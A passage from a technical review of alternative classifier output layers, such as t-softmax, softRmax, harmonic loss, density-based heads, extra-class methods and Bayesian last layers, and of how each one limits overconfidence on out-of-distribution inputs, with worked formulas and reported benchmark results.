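Antonello and Garner replace the Gaussians with t-distributions, which have a similar bell shape but heavier tails. A t-distribution results when the variance of a Gaussian is itself unknown and follows an inverse chi-squared distribution. With the identity matrix as the shared covariance and equal priors, their output function, t-softmax, is

p_i = (1 + ‖h − μ_i‖²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2) / Σ_j (1 + ‖h − μ_j‖²/ν)^(−(ν+1)/2)

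The positive number ν controls how fast the tails fall. The slope of a term's logarithm is −(ν + 1)d / (ν + d²). Its steepness grows in proportion to d near the centre, as for a Gaussian, and peaks at d = √ν. Far from the centre, the slope is approximately −(ν + 1)/d. With a larger ν, the probabilities therefore return to equality farther from the centre, and as ν grows without limit, the function approaches the Gaussian version. At ν = 1, each term is 1/(1 + d²).

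The final layer also has to change. Softmax can use any weights and offsets because ‖h‖² cancels, but in t-softmax ‖h‖² stays inside the brackets, and unrestricted weights and offsets could make the bracketed expression negative. Antonello and Garner use a quadratic layer, which learns only the centres μ_i and computes ‖h‖² − 2μ_iᵀh + ‖μ_i‖². For a batch of B inputs, this takes only K + B more inner products than a linear layer.

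The exponent (ν + 1)/2 comes from the t-distribution for a single variable; for N features, it would be (ν + N)/2. In Antonello and Garner's smaller networks, the head receives 100 features, so with ν = 1 the tails would fall as d⁻¹⁰¹ instead of d⁻², and a feature vector would have to be about 50 times further away to bring the odds equally close to 1. The simpler exponent therefore makes t-softmax revert at moderate distances. Antonello and Garner leave the relation between ν and the number of features to future research.

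In a toy problem with three classes in a plane, softmax gave one class a probability of 1 at a point far from the data, while t-softmax gave the three classes 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. To test t-softmax on images, Antonello and Garner trained small convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), and a 100-layer network on CIFAR-10. They used the largest t-softmax probability to detect OOD inputs and compared this method with ordinary softmax confidence and ODIN. ODIN divides the scores by a temperature and slightly changes each input in a direction computed from the network's gradient.

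On Fashion-MNIST, t-softmax detected OOD images better than softmax did, but had a slightly higher test error. ODIN detected them better still, though t-softmax matched it when the OOD images were greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs. On KMNIST, t-softmax had a slightly lower test error than softmax and came close to ODIN overall in detecting OOD images. But when those images came from Fashion-MNIST, it did worse than softmax for every tested ν except 5. Antonello and Garner nevertheless conclude that t-softmax consistently beats the softmax baseline on these two tasks, and recommend ν = 1. t-softmax was also faster than ODIN, taking 0.44 milliseconds per image compared with 2.58.

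The CIFAR-10 results were weaker. t-softmax clearly improved the detection of Gaussian noise, but it did worse than softmax on LSUN, a dataset of scene photographs. This may be because noise produces features far from every class centre, while an ordinary photograph's features may be close to one even if it shows none of the ten classes. The experiments didn't test this explanation, and they measured only detection, with metrics such as AUROC and FPR@95, not how close the probabilities came to 1/K.

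Antonello and Garner trace the idea to Bedworth and Heading, who showed in 1992 that t-distributions can prevent high-confidence predictions in regions without data.

### softRmax

Wang and Loog keep the unit vectors from their derivation of softmax and replace each Gaussian term with the inverse of the squared distance:

p_i = ‖z − e_i‖⁻² / Σ_j ‖z − e_j‖⁻²

This function, called softRmax, is based on the Cauchy distribution (the t-distribution with ν = 1) but omits the 1 in the denominator. A class's term therefore grows without limit as z approaches the class's unit vector, and the class's probability approaches 1.

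Their goal is conservativeness, which means that every class probability should be approximately 1/K as the length of the input grows without limit. They prove this property for a linear classifier and argue that it extends to neural networks. In a ReLU network, each score eventually changes at a constant rate along a ray. Unless all these rates are zero, ‖z‖ grows without limit, and the ratios between the distances from z to the unit vectors approach 1.

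This condition is weaker than the one radial softmax requires, because a single growing score is enough. With two equally common classes and scores of 0 and 100, softRmax gives probabilities of 0.495 and 0.505. Radial softmax with caps of 0.99 gives the first class 0.99, because its score is still at the peak.

softRmax also gives equal probabilities when all the scores are zero, since the origin is at a distance of 1 from every unit vector. With the factors π_i in place, the output there equals the class priors, whereas radial softmax with equal caps ranks the classes in reverse order of their priors. This matters if OOD inputs produce small features, as Kang and colleagues found, and the final layer's offsets are small too.

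Wang and Loog tested conservativeness with the fast gradient sign method, an attack that shifts every pixel by a fixed amount ε in the direction that increases the loss. With ε = 100, more than 300 times the largest value in their accuracy tests, a softmax network for MNIST assigned probability 1 to a wrong class for every image. The softRmax network's average probability for the wrong class stayed near chance. This supports the claim about the limit, but such images look nothing like the unfamiliar images a deployed classifier would receive. Wang and Loog did not test OOD detection, which they suggest for future work.

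On unaltered test images, the two functions were about equally accurate:

| Dataset | softmax | softRmax |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.80% | 97.78% |
| CIFAR-10 | 80.31% | 80.28% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61.43% | 61.04% |

Wang and Loog trained all these networks without data augmentation. They add that softRmax, like softmax, needs good initial weights to avoid vanishing gradients. The slow tails help explain why. When a score vector is far from every unit vector, the probabilities are almost equal and hardly change as the vector moves, so the gradient is small.

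softRmax also made networks more resistant to small adversarial changes. Ingendaa (2024), in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function*, a bachelor's thesis that Loog supervised, found the same benefit against white-box attacks, in which the attacker has access to the network.

### The Radial Prediction Layer

Herta and Voigt (2019), in *Radial Prediction Layers*, used class terms very similar to those of radial softmax a year before Vagel presented it as a novel activation function in 2020. Their head gives each class a fixed prototype at a distance a from the origin along the class's own axis. The probability of class i is exp(−βd_i), where d_i is the distance from the network's output vector to prototype i and β is a positive constant. As in radial softmax, the term peaks at a distance of zero and decays exponentially. Vagel added the floor and divided each term by the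 sum of the terms.

Herta and Voigt deliberately do not divide their probabilities by the sum, so the total can be much less than 1, and every probability approaches zero far from the prototypes. They call this an open-world assumption, since the input may belong to a class absent from the training data. If they did divide by the sum, the constant slope of −βd would prevent reversion, and the odds between two classes could stay as high as exp(√2 βa), because the prototypes are √2 a apart. Distributing the missing probability among the classes in proportion to their priors would make the output revert to the priors.

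The missing division also affects training. The loss for an example of class y is −log exp(−βd_y) = βd_y, which is the distance to the correct prototype times a constant. Suppose that 70% of the examples with a certain appearance belong to class 1 and 30% to class 2. The average loss is then β(0.7d_1 + 0.3d_2), which is lowest exactly at the first prototype, because any step towards the second increases 0.7d_1 by more than it decreases 0.3d_2. The best output under this loss therefore gives class 1 a probability of 1 instead of 0.7. This may partly explain why, to Herta and Voigt's surprise, their layer made nearly the same predictions after training on data with 10% random labels as it did without the noise. Training does not determine β, which only rescales the loss, so the designer has to choose it. A larger β lowers every probability.

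On MNIST, the layer reached 98.80% accuracy, compared with 98.78% for softmax. On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 classes, a network with the layer reached 78.7% when trained from scratch. Herta and Voigt compare this with the 74.5% published for the original softmax network, but they also changed other parts of the network, such as the size of its fully connected layers, so the difference is weak evidence of the layer's effect.

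The paper tests OOD behaviour by training on some of the ImageNet classes and treating the others as novel. Histograms show mostly low probabilities for the novel classes and higher ones for the familiar classes. The paper reports no AUROC or similar measure, and no softmax results on the same novel classes.

### Harmonic loss and the cost of a high exponent

A third polynomial head came from research on interpretability. Baek, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonic Loss Trains Interpretable AI Models*, compute the distance d_i from the feature vector to a learned weight vector w_i for each class, and set

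p_i = d_i⁻ⁿ / Σ_j d_j⁻ⁿ

The loss is the usual −log p_y. With n = 2 and the unit vectors as fixed centres, the formula becomes softRmax. Baek and colleagues wanted weight vectors that people could read as class centres, and training that does not push the weights towards infinity. Harmonic loss reaches zero when the feature vector coincides with its class centre, whereas the usual loss with softmax never reaches zero. In a toy problem with two training points, the length of the weights levelled off under harmonic loss and kept growing under softmax.

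Accuracy again changed little. A single-layer network reached 92.49% on MNIST with harmonic loss and 92.50% with softmax. For GPT-2, a small language model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the validation loss after 10,000 training steps was 3.146 with harmonic loss and 3.159 with softmax. But the harmonic model used a learning rate ten times as high, so the small gain may not come from the output function.

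The exponent n determines how far an input must be from the data before the classifier reverts. Baek and colleagues suggest setting n to about √D, where D is the number of dimensions the data effectively occupy. In D dimensions, the distances between random points typically differ by only about one part in √D, so it takes an exponent of about √D to turn these differences into clearly different probabilities. They used n = 1 for small algorithmic tasks and n ≈ 28, the square root of 768, for GPT-2.

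Far from the data, a high exponent has the opposite of the desired effect. For two class centres 1 apart, seen along their line from a distance R, the odds are (1 + 1/R)ⁿ, or about e^(n/R). The nearer class then has the following probability:

| Exponent | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 | 0.52 | 0.502 | 0.5002 |
| n = 2 | 0.55 | 0.505 | 0.5005 |
| n = 28 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.507 |

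For two equally common classes whose centres are a distance c apart, both probabilities are within ε of 0.5 once R is at least nc/(4ε). With ε = 0.01, this distance is 50c for n = 2 and 700c for n = 28. Halving ε doubles it, whereas in radial softmax halving ε adds only ln 2, or about 0.7, to how far every score must be from zero. Polynomial terms therefore remove the false certainty fairly early, but the probabilities then approach their far-field values slowly.

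GPT-2's feature vectors may never get that far, because the layer normalisation just before the output layer limits their length. Baek and colleagues did not test their models on out-of-distribution inputs.

Miller-Golub, Coil and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Harmonic Loss via Non-Euclidean Distance Layers*, fixed n at 1 and replaced the Euclidean distance in the same formula with many others. They too ran no OOD tests. The low exponent favours early reversion, but the accuracy of the original Euclidean version varied widely. On CIFAR-10, a 50-layer residual network reached 91.9% with it and 84.3% with softmax. On CIFAR-100, a small convolutional network reached 24.1% with it and 38.0% with softmax. The low exponent may have contributed to the poor CIFAR-100 result, because with 100 classes and n = 1, a class gets a probability of 0.9 only if the feature vector is 891 times closer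 to its centre than to all the others. Across 16 combinations of dataset and network, none of the other distances was significantly more accurate than the Euclidean one.

Whether the head reverts at all also depends on the choice of distance. Miller-Golub and colleagues recommend cosine distance as the best all-round option, but it depends only on the angle between the feature vector and the class centre. Lengthening the feature vector without changing its direction therefore leaves every probability unchanged and never brings the output closer to 1/K. Bray–Curtis distance, which divides the summed differences between two vectors by the sum of their absolute entries, does make the head revert, because it approaches 1 for every class as the features grow.

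Whether the Euclidean version reverts to class priors depends on which of two formulas the experiments used. The main text of Miller-Golub and colleagues gives the harmonic formula with 1/d, which reverts. Their appendix describes a layer that passes negative distances to softmax, which makes each class term exp(−d). With that term, the odds between two classes stay at e^c however far out the feature vector is along the line through their centres, where c is the distance between the centres.

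## Heads that measure distance, density or outlier membership

Radial softmax and the polynomial heads compute how unfamiliar an input is from the same quantities that determine its class. Other methods measure unfamiliarity separately, using the distance to the nearest training example, an estimate of the density of training examples around the input, or the output of a classifier trained to recognise outliers.

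The case for a separate signal is that classification training rewards a network only for telling the classes apart. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz point out in *Unified uncertainty calibration* (2023) that networks tend to discard information irrelevant to their classes, even if it could reveal an unfamiliar input. Training a network to separate cows from camels, for example, does little to preserve the features that distinguish both from a screwdriver. The methods differ mainly in where the signal enters the calculation, which largely determines their outputs far from the training data.

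### Inside the exponent

Alongside their theorem on ReLU networks, Hein and colleagues proved that radial basis function (RBF) networks lose confidence far from the training data. An RBF network computes each class score as a weighted sum of bumps, one centred on each training input x_l:

z_k(x) = Σ_l a_kl exp(−γ‖x − x_l‖²)

Training sets the weights a_kl, and γ controls how narrow the bumps are. Ordinary softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. Far from every training input, the bumps vanish, so the scores approach zero and each class gets a probability of about 1/K.

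The theorem also gives a distance. Let r be the distance from x to the nearest training input. For each pair of classes, add up the absolute differences between their weights, and let W be the largest of these sums. No bump exceeds exp(−γr²), so two scores can differ by at most δ = W exp(−γr²). The softmax probability of class k is 1 / Σ_j exp(z_j − z_k), which therefore lies between exp(−δ)/K and exp(δ)/K. Every probability is within ε of 1/K if δ is at most ln(1 + Kε), or equivalently if

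r² ≥ (1/γ) ln(W / ln(1 + Kε))

With ten classes, γ = 1, W = 100 and ε = 0.01, the required distance is 2.64. Making the weights a hundred times larger increases it only to 3.40, because the distance depends on W through the square root of a logarithm.

Adding a fixed bias of ln π_k to each score makes the probabilities far from the training data approach the class priors instead of 1/K. Each probability then lies between π_k exp(−δ) and π_k exp(δ), so at a distance of 2.64 it is within a factor of 1.1 of its prior. Softmax needs no modification because the terms exp(z_k) no longer grow or vanish far from the data. They approach π_k, the same floor that Vagel adds explicitly in radial softmax.

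The theorem applies to distances between raw inputs, and Meinke and Hein note that Euclidean distance is a relatively poor measure of how different two images are. Placing the bumps in a network's feature space may give a better measure, but the guarantee then covers only inputs whose features lie far from those of the training data. Hein and colleagues call a similar result for neural networks a very important open problem.

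Bui and Liu (2023), in *Density-Softmax*, make the scores of an ordinary network fade by multiplying them by an estimate of the data density:

p_i = exp(ρ(h) z_i) / Σ_j exp(ρ(h) z_j)

Here ρ(h) is the density of the training features at h, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Where it is close enough to zero, every exponent is near zero and each class gets a probability of about 1/K. The factor works like a temperature of 1/ρ(h) that rises as the density falls, whereas ordinary temperature scaling uses the same temperature for every input.

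Training uses no outlier examples and takes three steps. The first step trains the whole network with cross-entropy and a penalty meant to keep the features from changing faster than the input. The second freezes the feature extractor and fits a normalizing flow, an invertible network that gives an exact density for any feature vector. The third retrains the final layer with the density factor in place.

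For the probabilities to become uniform, the density must fall faster than the gaps between scores grow. With two classes, both probabilities are within 0.01 of 0.5 only if ρ times the gap is below 0.04. For a gap of 200, as in Vagel's toy network, ρ would have to be below 0.0002. A Gaussian density would eventually fall fast enough, because the scores are linear in the features, but a normalizing flow's density is not guaranteed to. Meinke and Hein avoided flows in their method because nothing directly controls a flow's density far from the data, and earlier work had found flows assigning high densities to unfamiliar inputs.

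Bui and Liu justify uniform probabilities with a worst-case argument. If an adversary can choose the true label probabilities on OOD inputs, predicting 1/K for every class minimises the worst possible Brier score, a measure of squared error. The full solution is a mixture with uniform probabilities, like Meinke and Hein's. Density-Softmax matches this mixture only when ρ is 0 or 1. For two classes whose scores differ by 4, Density-Softmax with ρ = 0.5 gives the top class a probability of 0.88, while an equal mixture gives 0.74.

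Bui and Liu tested their method on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, including shifted data, and found it competitive with the best existing methods. It requires only one pass through one network.

Schmaltz (2025), in *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, changes the base of softmax as well as the exponent:

s_i = (2 + q)^(d z_i) / Σ_j (2 + q)^(d z_j)

The similarity measure q is the number of consecutive training examples, counting outwards from the one nearest to the input in feature space, that were classified correctly and have the same label as the classifier's prediction for the input. To find the distance measure d, Schmaltz calculates, for each class, the share of held-out examples that lie further from their nearest training example than the input does from its own. The lowest of these shares is d.

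Once the input is further away than every held-out example of any one class, d is 0 and all classes get exactly 1/K. The function therefore reaches this value at a finite distance in feature space instead of only approaching it. Setting q = e − 2 and d = 1 gives ordinary softmax. No real input produces this setting, since q is a whole number and e − 2 is about 0.72, but Schmaltz uses it for the first pass through the training data.

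The next table shows the effect for two classes whose scores differ by 2.

| Setting | Probability of the top class |
|---|---|
| Softmax (q = e − 2, d = 1) | 0.88 |
| q = 100, d = 1 | 0.9999 |
| q = 100, d = 0.1 | 0.72 |
| q = 0, d = 1 | 0.80 |
| d = 0, any q | 0.50 |

Schmaltz tested the method on two language models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct and Mixtral 8x7B. A small added network, the adaptor, used each model's hidden states to classify film reviews as positive or negative. A second test set contained social media posts instead of reviews. Each method accepted only the predictions that met its criterion for 95% reliability. The results for Phi-3.5 were:

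| Method | Reviews accepted | Accuracy on these | Posts accepted | Accuracy on these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax on the model's own yes-or-no answer | 98% | 93% | 96% | 78% |
| Softmax on the adaptor | 84% | 99% | about 10% | 85% |
| Schmaltz's method | 68% | 99% | under 2% | 100% |

Of these three, only Schmaltz's method stayed above 95% accuracy on the posts, and it did so by rejecting almost all of them. It also rejected more of the familiar reviews than the softmax adaptor did, with no gain in accuracy. The method combines the new function with a selection rule that also requires enough similar training examples, so the results for the posts do not show how much the function itself contributed. In a harder test with true and false statements, the method accepted 12% of the statements for Phi-3.5 and classified them all correctly, but it accepted none for Mixtral.

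Schmaltz assumes roughly equal class sizes, so uniform probabilities and the class priors are almost the same. For classes of unequal size, multiplying each class's term by π_i would make both this function and Density-Softmax revert to the priors. Schmaltz's method also has to store the feature vectors of all training examples and search them for every new input.

### A separate kernel for each class

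Van Amersfoort and colleagues removed softmax altogether in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020). Their method, deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), gives each class a centroid e_i, which follows a moving average of that class's features during training. A matrix W_i first transforms the feature vector h for class i. The class's output, in the form given by *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024), is then

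k_i = exp(−‖W_i h − e_i‖² / (2nσ²))

where n is the number of coordinates and σ is a length scale. The output is 1 at the centroid and approaches 0 far from it. The class with the largest k_i is the prediction, and that value is the confidence. *probly* (2026), a software library for estimating uncertainty, uses 512 coordinates and σ = 0.1. With these settings, a typical difference (root mean square) of 0.1 per coordinate gives k_i = 0.61, and a difference of 0.3 gives 0.01.

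The outputs need not sum to 1, because training treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question. The loss is −log k_i for the correct class plus −log(1 − k_j) for each of the others. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) describes this loss as a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that the true probabilities give the lowest expected loss. For examples that look alike but split 70:30 between two classes, the best outputs are therefore 0.7 and 0.3, whereas the Radial Prediction Layer's loss favours an output of 1 for the more common class.

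When the transformed features are far from all the centroids, every k_i is close to 0. This marks the input as unfamiliar but does not give a distribution over the classes. Dividing the outputs by their sum would bring back the overconfidence, because they are Gaussian functions of distance. Adding a floor first, as in radial softmax, avoids this:

p_i = (k_i + κπ_i) / (Σ_j k_j + κ)

This version reverts to the class priors. With κ = 0.01 and ten equally common classes, its probability cap is about 0.99.

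DUQ can be difficult to train. *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* adds a gradient penalty, which keeps the features sensitive to changes in the input. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) applied DUQ to CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with a 50-layer network, but could not train a reasonable model until it replaced the penalty with a different constraint, spectral normalization. DUQ then scored 88.7 ± 6.3 at detecting SVHN house numbers, compared with 82.9 ± 0.9 for an ensemble of ordinary networks. The wide margin of error suggests that DUQ's score varied considerably between runs.

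In the same test, deep deterministic uncertainty (DDU) scored 89.6 ± 1.6. DDU keeps the softmax classifier and, after training, fits a Gaussian to the features of each class. The combined density separately measures how familiar an input is. It does not affect the class probabilities, which can still approach 0 and 1 far from the data, so a user has to check both outputs. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, cites a warning from Postels and colleagues that the reliability of such single-network methods depends on the architecture and how the network is trained.

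### The weight in a mixture

A familiarity signal can also set how much weight the classifier's output gets in a mixture with fixed probabilities. The mixture of Meinke and Hein, called certified certain uncertainty (CCU), uses two densities over the input space, g_in for in-distribution inputs and g_out for OOD inputs. If q_i is the softmax probability of class i and the two kinds of input are equally likely in advance, the output is

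p_i = (g_in(x) q_i + g_out(x) / K) / (g_in(x) + g_out(x))

Each density is a sum of 100 Gaussians. Meinke and Hein used the 80 Million Tiny Images dataset as a stand-in for all possible images, to fit g_out and to train the classifier on outliers.

The guarantee holds because training keeps every Gaussian in g_out at least twice as wide as the widest one in g_in. Far from the data, g_in therefore falls much faster than g_out, and g_in/g_out approaches zero. No class probability can exceed (1/K)(1 + (K − 1) g_in/g_out), so all of them approach 1/K, even when the classifier inside the mixture is a ReLU network whose confidence grows away from the data. By the same argument, replacing 1/K with π_i would make the probabilities approach the class priors.

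The distance required depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose the densities are single Gaussians with the same centre and widths σ and 2σ. In D dimensions, the ratio of the narrower Gaussian to the wider one is 2^D at the centre and 2^D exp(−3r²/(8σ²)) at distance r. For ten classes and the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the bound guarantees that no probability exceeds 0.11 once r reaches about 38σ. This is only about a third further out than a typical in-distribution point, which lies 28σ from the centre because small deviations add up over many dimensions.

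CCU also has a bound on confidence that holds over a whole ball of inputs. Meinke and Hein took 200 images of uniform noise and calculated the largest ball around each in which CCU's confidence could not exceed 1.1/K. They then searched these balls for the images that gave other classifiers the highest confidence. In every ball, they found an image on which ordinary softmax was more confident than its median on familiar test images.

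The search was just as successful against outlier exposure, which trains softmax to output uniform probabilities on outlier images. Yet outlier exposure had an AUROC of at least 0.976 on unaltered uniform noise. The search never succeeded against CCU, as the proof implies.

On realistic images, CCU did about as well as outlier exposure. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC for SVHN was 0.958 with ordinary softmax, 0.988 with outlier exposure, and 0.982 with CCU. For CIFAR-100 images, the figures were 0.873, 0.953 and 0.942. Outlier exposure has no density models, so most of the improvement on such images probably comes from the outlier data, while the density models provide the guarantee. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the test error rose from 23.3% with ordinary softmax to 25.9% with CCU, although Meinke and Hein report no loss of accuracy.

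Dey, LeVine and colleagues (2022), in *Deep discriminative to kernel generative modeling*, need no outlier data because a constant takes the place of the outlier density. They begin with a trained random forest or ReLU network, which divides the input space into regions. For each class, they fit a Gaussian to the training examples in each region, also counting similar examples from other regions at a lower weight. The sum of these Gaussians estimates the class's density, g_k(x). They then add the same constant δ to every class density and apply Bayes' theorem:

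p_k = π_k (g_k(x) + δ) / Σ_j π_j (g_j(x) + δ)

Far from the data, the densities vanish and δ cancels, which leaves p_k = π_k. These probabilities are uniform only when the classes are equally common. Dey and colleagues often describe them as uniform, although their formal statement of the goal specifies the class priors.

The formula is again a mixture of the classifier's output, with weight g/(g + δ), and the class priors, with weight δ/(g + δ). Here g is the overall density, Σ_j π_j g_j(x). Radial softmax has the same structure, with peak terms in place of densities.

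Dey and colleagues choose δ so that it has little effect near the data. They set it to the lowest density of any training example under its own class's model, divided by CN, where N is the number of training examples and C is a constant. With N = 1,000 and C = 1, the classifier's weight is at least 0.99 at every training example from a class with a prior of 0.1.

The experiments used two-class data in a small square and evaluated the models both inside and outside it. The forest and the network remained confident outside the square, while the kernel versions did not. In at least one test the classes were equally common, so the results could not show whether the outputs reverted to the priors or to uniform probabilities. The method works directly in the input space, and Dey and colleagues studied it only in low dimensions. With large samples, the original models usually classified at least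 as well as the kernel versions.

### Training softmax on outliers

Hein and colleagues also tried to reduce overconfidence through training, without changing the network or softmax. Their first method, confidence enhancing data augmentation (CEDA), fills half of each training batch with noise images. These are either training images with shuffled pixels or images of random pixels, and a filter then smooths them all. The loss on these images is the logarithm of the highest class probability, so it is lowest when all classes are equally probable.

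The second method, adversarial confidence enhanced training (ACET), changes each pixel of each noise image by up to 0.3 to make the network as confident as possible, then trains the network to be less confident on the altered image. The table gives the mean confidence of networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Test data | Normal training | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (familiar) | 0.949 | 0.946 | 0.948 |
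| Smoothed noise | 0.825 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| Noise altered to raise confidence | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| SVHN house numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 | 0.263 |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 0.764 | 0.761 | 0.764 |

Training on noise generalized well to images of house numbers but not at all to photographs that resemble those in CIFAR-10. Only ACET handled the altered noise. The test error was 8.87% for both normal training and CEDA, and 8.44% for ACET.

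Neither method changes the value that confidence approaches far from the training data, because the trained networks are still ReLU networks with softmax. After ACET training, random noise still reached 99.9% confidence when scaled up, although it usually had to be scaled further. Compared with normal training, the median scaling factor was more than five times as high for CIFAR-10 and almost twice as high for SVHN, but no higher for CIFAR-100. For MNIST, it was about 3 × 10¹⁵, which takes inputs far beyond any realistic range.

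ACET also helped when Hein and colleagues projected the scaled images back to valid pixel values. The share of images with confidence above 95% fell to 0% for MNIST and CIFAR-100 and to 3.4% for CIFAR-10, but it was still 50.2% for SVHN.

Both losses push the probabilities towards 1/K. Using −Σ_i π_i log p_i instead would push them towards the class priors on outliers, since this loss is lowest when p_i = π_i for every class. It would still control predictions only on outliers similar to those in training.

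### An extra class

Rashid and colleagues combine outlier training with a change to the architecture. Their method, PreLoad, adds an extra class for OOD inputs, with the score

z_(K+1) = Σ_m w_m h_m² + b

where h_m is the m-th feature and every weight w_m is positive. The ordinary scores are linear in the features, so they grow more slowly. Rashid and colleagues prove that, for a ReLU network, the extra class eventually has the highest probability along almost every ray, under a condition like the one in the theorem of Hein and colleagues. Their proof has the features grow without limit, in which case the extra class's probability approaches 1.

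The proof does not establish how far away this happens. Suppose there is a single feature h, class A scores 10h, and the extra class scores 0.1h². At h = 50, class A leads by 250, which makes the classifier almost certain of it. The two scores become equal only at h = 100. Training on outliers can bring this point closer by raising the extra class's score on them. Rashid and colleagues used 300,000 outlier images for this purpose.

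PreLoad outputs a distribution over K + 1 classes. Dividing the extra class's probability among the original classes in proportion to their priors would make predictions revert to the priors far from the training data, as it would for the extra output of Możejko and colleagues. Discarding the extra class and rescaling the rest to sum to 1 would instead restore ordinary softmax, including its overconfidence.

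Rashid and colleagues compared PreLoad with several other methods on two kinds of OOD input. The "far-away" inputs were random noise multiplied by 10,000. The others came from six datasets with normal pixel values, two of which were noise. The table gives the FPR@95 (lower is better) for networks trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Trained on outlier images | Far-away noise | Six OOD datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
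| Softmax | No | 1.000 | 0.511 |
| DDU | No | 0.000 | 0.380 |
| Outlier exposure | Yes | 1.000 | 0.117 |
| Extra class with a linear score | Yes | 0.200 | 0.057 |
| PreLoad | Yes | 0.000 | 0.060 |

On the six datasets, the methods trained on outlier images did much better than the other two. An extra class with a linear score did as well as PreLoad on these datasets, so the squared features seem to matter only far from the training data. On far-away noise, the linear version averaged 0.200 with a standard error of the same size, which is what one complete failure in five runs would produce.

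The comparison slightly favours the methods with an extra class. As Rashid and colleagues acknowledge, these methods detect OOD inputs using the extra class's probability, which is trained directly on outliers, while softmax and outlier exposure use the highest probability among the ordinary classes.

PreLoad had mixed results on familiar images that were gradually altered. Rashid and colleagues found that a version of it that starts from an ordinary trained network had the lowest calibration error on digits rotated more than 30 degrees. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, however, outlier exposure was better calibrated.

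An extra class can be trained without outlier images. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz start with any existing measure of unfamiliarity, such as the average distance to the nearest validation examples in feature space. They take a validation set of familiar inputs and relabel the 5% with the highest values as members of the extra class. They then use cross-entropy on the relabelled set to fit a function that converts the measure into a score for this class.

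On benchmarks based on ImageNet, this worked better than rejecting every input above a fixed threshold. However, the function is fitted only to familiar inputs, so the value far from the training data depends on whether the function grows faster than the ordinary scores. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz warn that, before calibration, an unfamiliarity measure can grow too slowly to do this.

The extra class can stand for the classifier's own mistakes instead of unfamiliar inputs. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Network Classifiers on Out-of-Distribution Datasets*, Shao, Yang and Ren (2020) train a small network that takes the K class scores of an existing classifier and outputs K + 1 probabilities. Training examples that the classifier gets right keep their labels, and those it gets wrong go into the extra class. One version of the final confidence is √(μ(1 − ν)), where μ is the new probability of the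 predicted class and ν is the probability of the extra class. With μ = 0.6 and ν = 0.3, this gives 0.65.

The method adjusts only the confidence in the predicted class, so it does not specify how to divide the remaining probability among the other classes. Shao and colleagues found that, on OOD image and document datasets, it was consistently better calibrated than earlier adjustments such as temperature scaling. But it had a data advantage because it learns from labelled examples of the new dataset. A simplified version can be adapted to another dataset by refitting only K + 2 parameters, which takes fewer labels, but nothing constrains its confidence on inputs unlike the labelled ones.

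## Bayesian and evidential heads

Bayesian and evidential heads aim to derive low confidence from an explicit representation of epistemic uncertainty, whereas density models and extra classes treat unfamiliarity as a property of the input. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of data, so more examples should reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty lies in the data itself. For example, a fair coin lands heads half the time, however many tosses have been recorded. Softmax probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 could reflect either kind. A Bayesian head represents epistemic uncertainty as a probability distribution over its weights, while an evidential head directly outputs a distribution over the class probabilities.

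### A Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights

Ordinary training produces one set of weights, although many others fit the training examples almost as well. Their predictions tend to agree near the training data and differ elsewhere. A Bayesian head averages these predictions in proportion to the posterior probability of each set of weights, which is its probability given the training data.

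Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, analysed the case of two classes and a single score, whose sign determines the predicted class. In the simplest version, the feature layers stay fixed, and the last layer's weights follow a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. For a feature vector h, the score is then also Gaussian, with mean m = μᵀh and variance v = hᵀΣh. The probability of the first class is the average of the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), over this distribution. There is no exact formula for the average, but a standard approximation is

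p ≈ σ(m / √(1 + πv/8))

Here π is the number 3.14, not a class prior. A larger variance shrinks the score towards zero, which brings p closer to 0.5. The variance never changes the sign of the score, so the predicted class is the same as with the weights μ alone.

The Laplace approximation provides μ and Σ for a network that is already trained. μ is the trained weights, and Σ is the inverse of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, including the penalty on large weights. Where the loss curves steeply, the data determine the weights well and the variance is small. The designer chooses only σ₀², the prior variance of the weights. This prior describes beliefs about the weights before any data and is unrelated to the class priors.

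Far from the data, the features of a ReLU network grow in proportion to a scaling factor δ. The mean score then grows as δm₁ and its variance as δ²v₁, where m₁ and v₁ depend on the direction. The shrunken score is

δm₁ / √(1 + πδ²v₁/8), which tends to m₁ / √(πv₁/8)

The growth in the numerator and denominator cancels, so confidence levels off below 1. Kristiadi and colleagues show that this limit is at most σ(‖μ‖ / √(πs/8)) in every direction, where s is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ.

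In a fixed feature direction, however, the shrunken score moves away from zero as δ grows, so the prediction becomes more confident as it approaches the limit. With m₁ = 4 and v₁ = 1, for example, confidence rises from 0.967 at δ = 1 towards a limit of 0.998. Confidence can fall with distance from the data only if the features turn towards directions in which the data determine the weights less well. The head therefore caps confidence at a level that depends on direction, but it does not make the output revert to the class priors or to 0.5.

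Raising σ₀² lowers the cap, but it also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues chose σ₀² to balance good predictions on validation images against uncertain predictions on noise, so their results partly reflect tuning on noise. The table shows the mean confidence of two-class networks on test images and on noise images whose pixel values were multiplied by 100.

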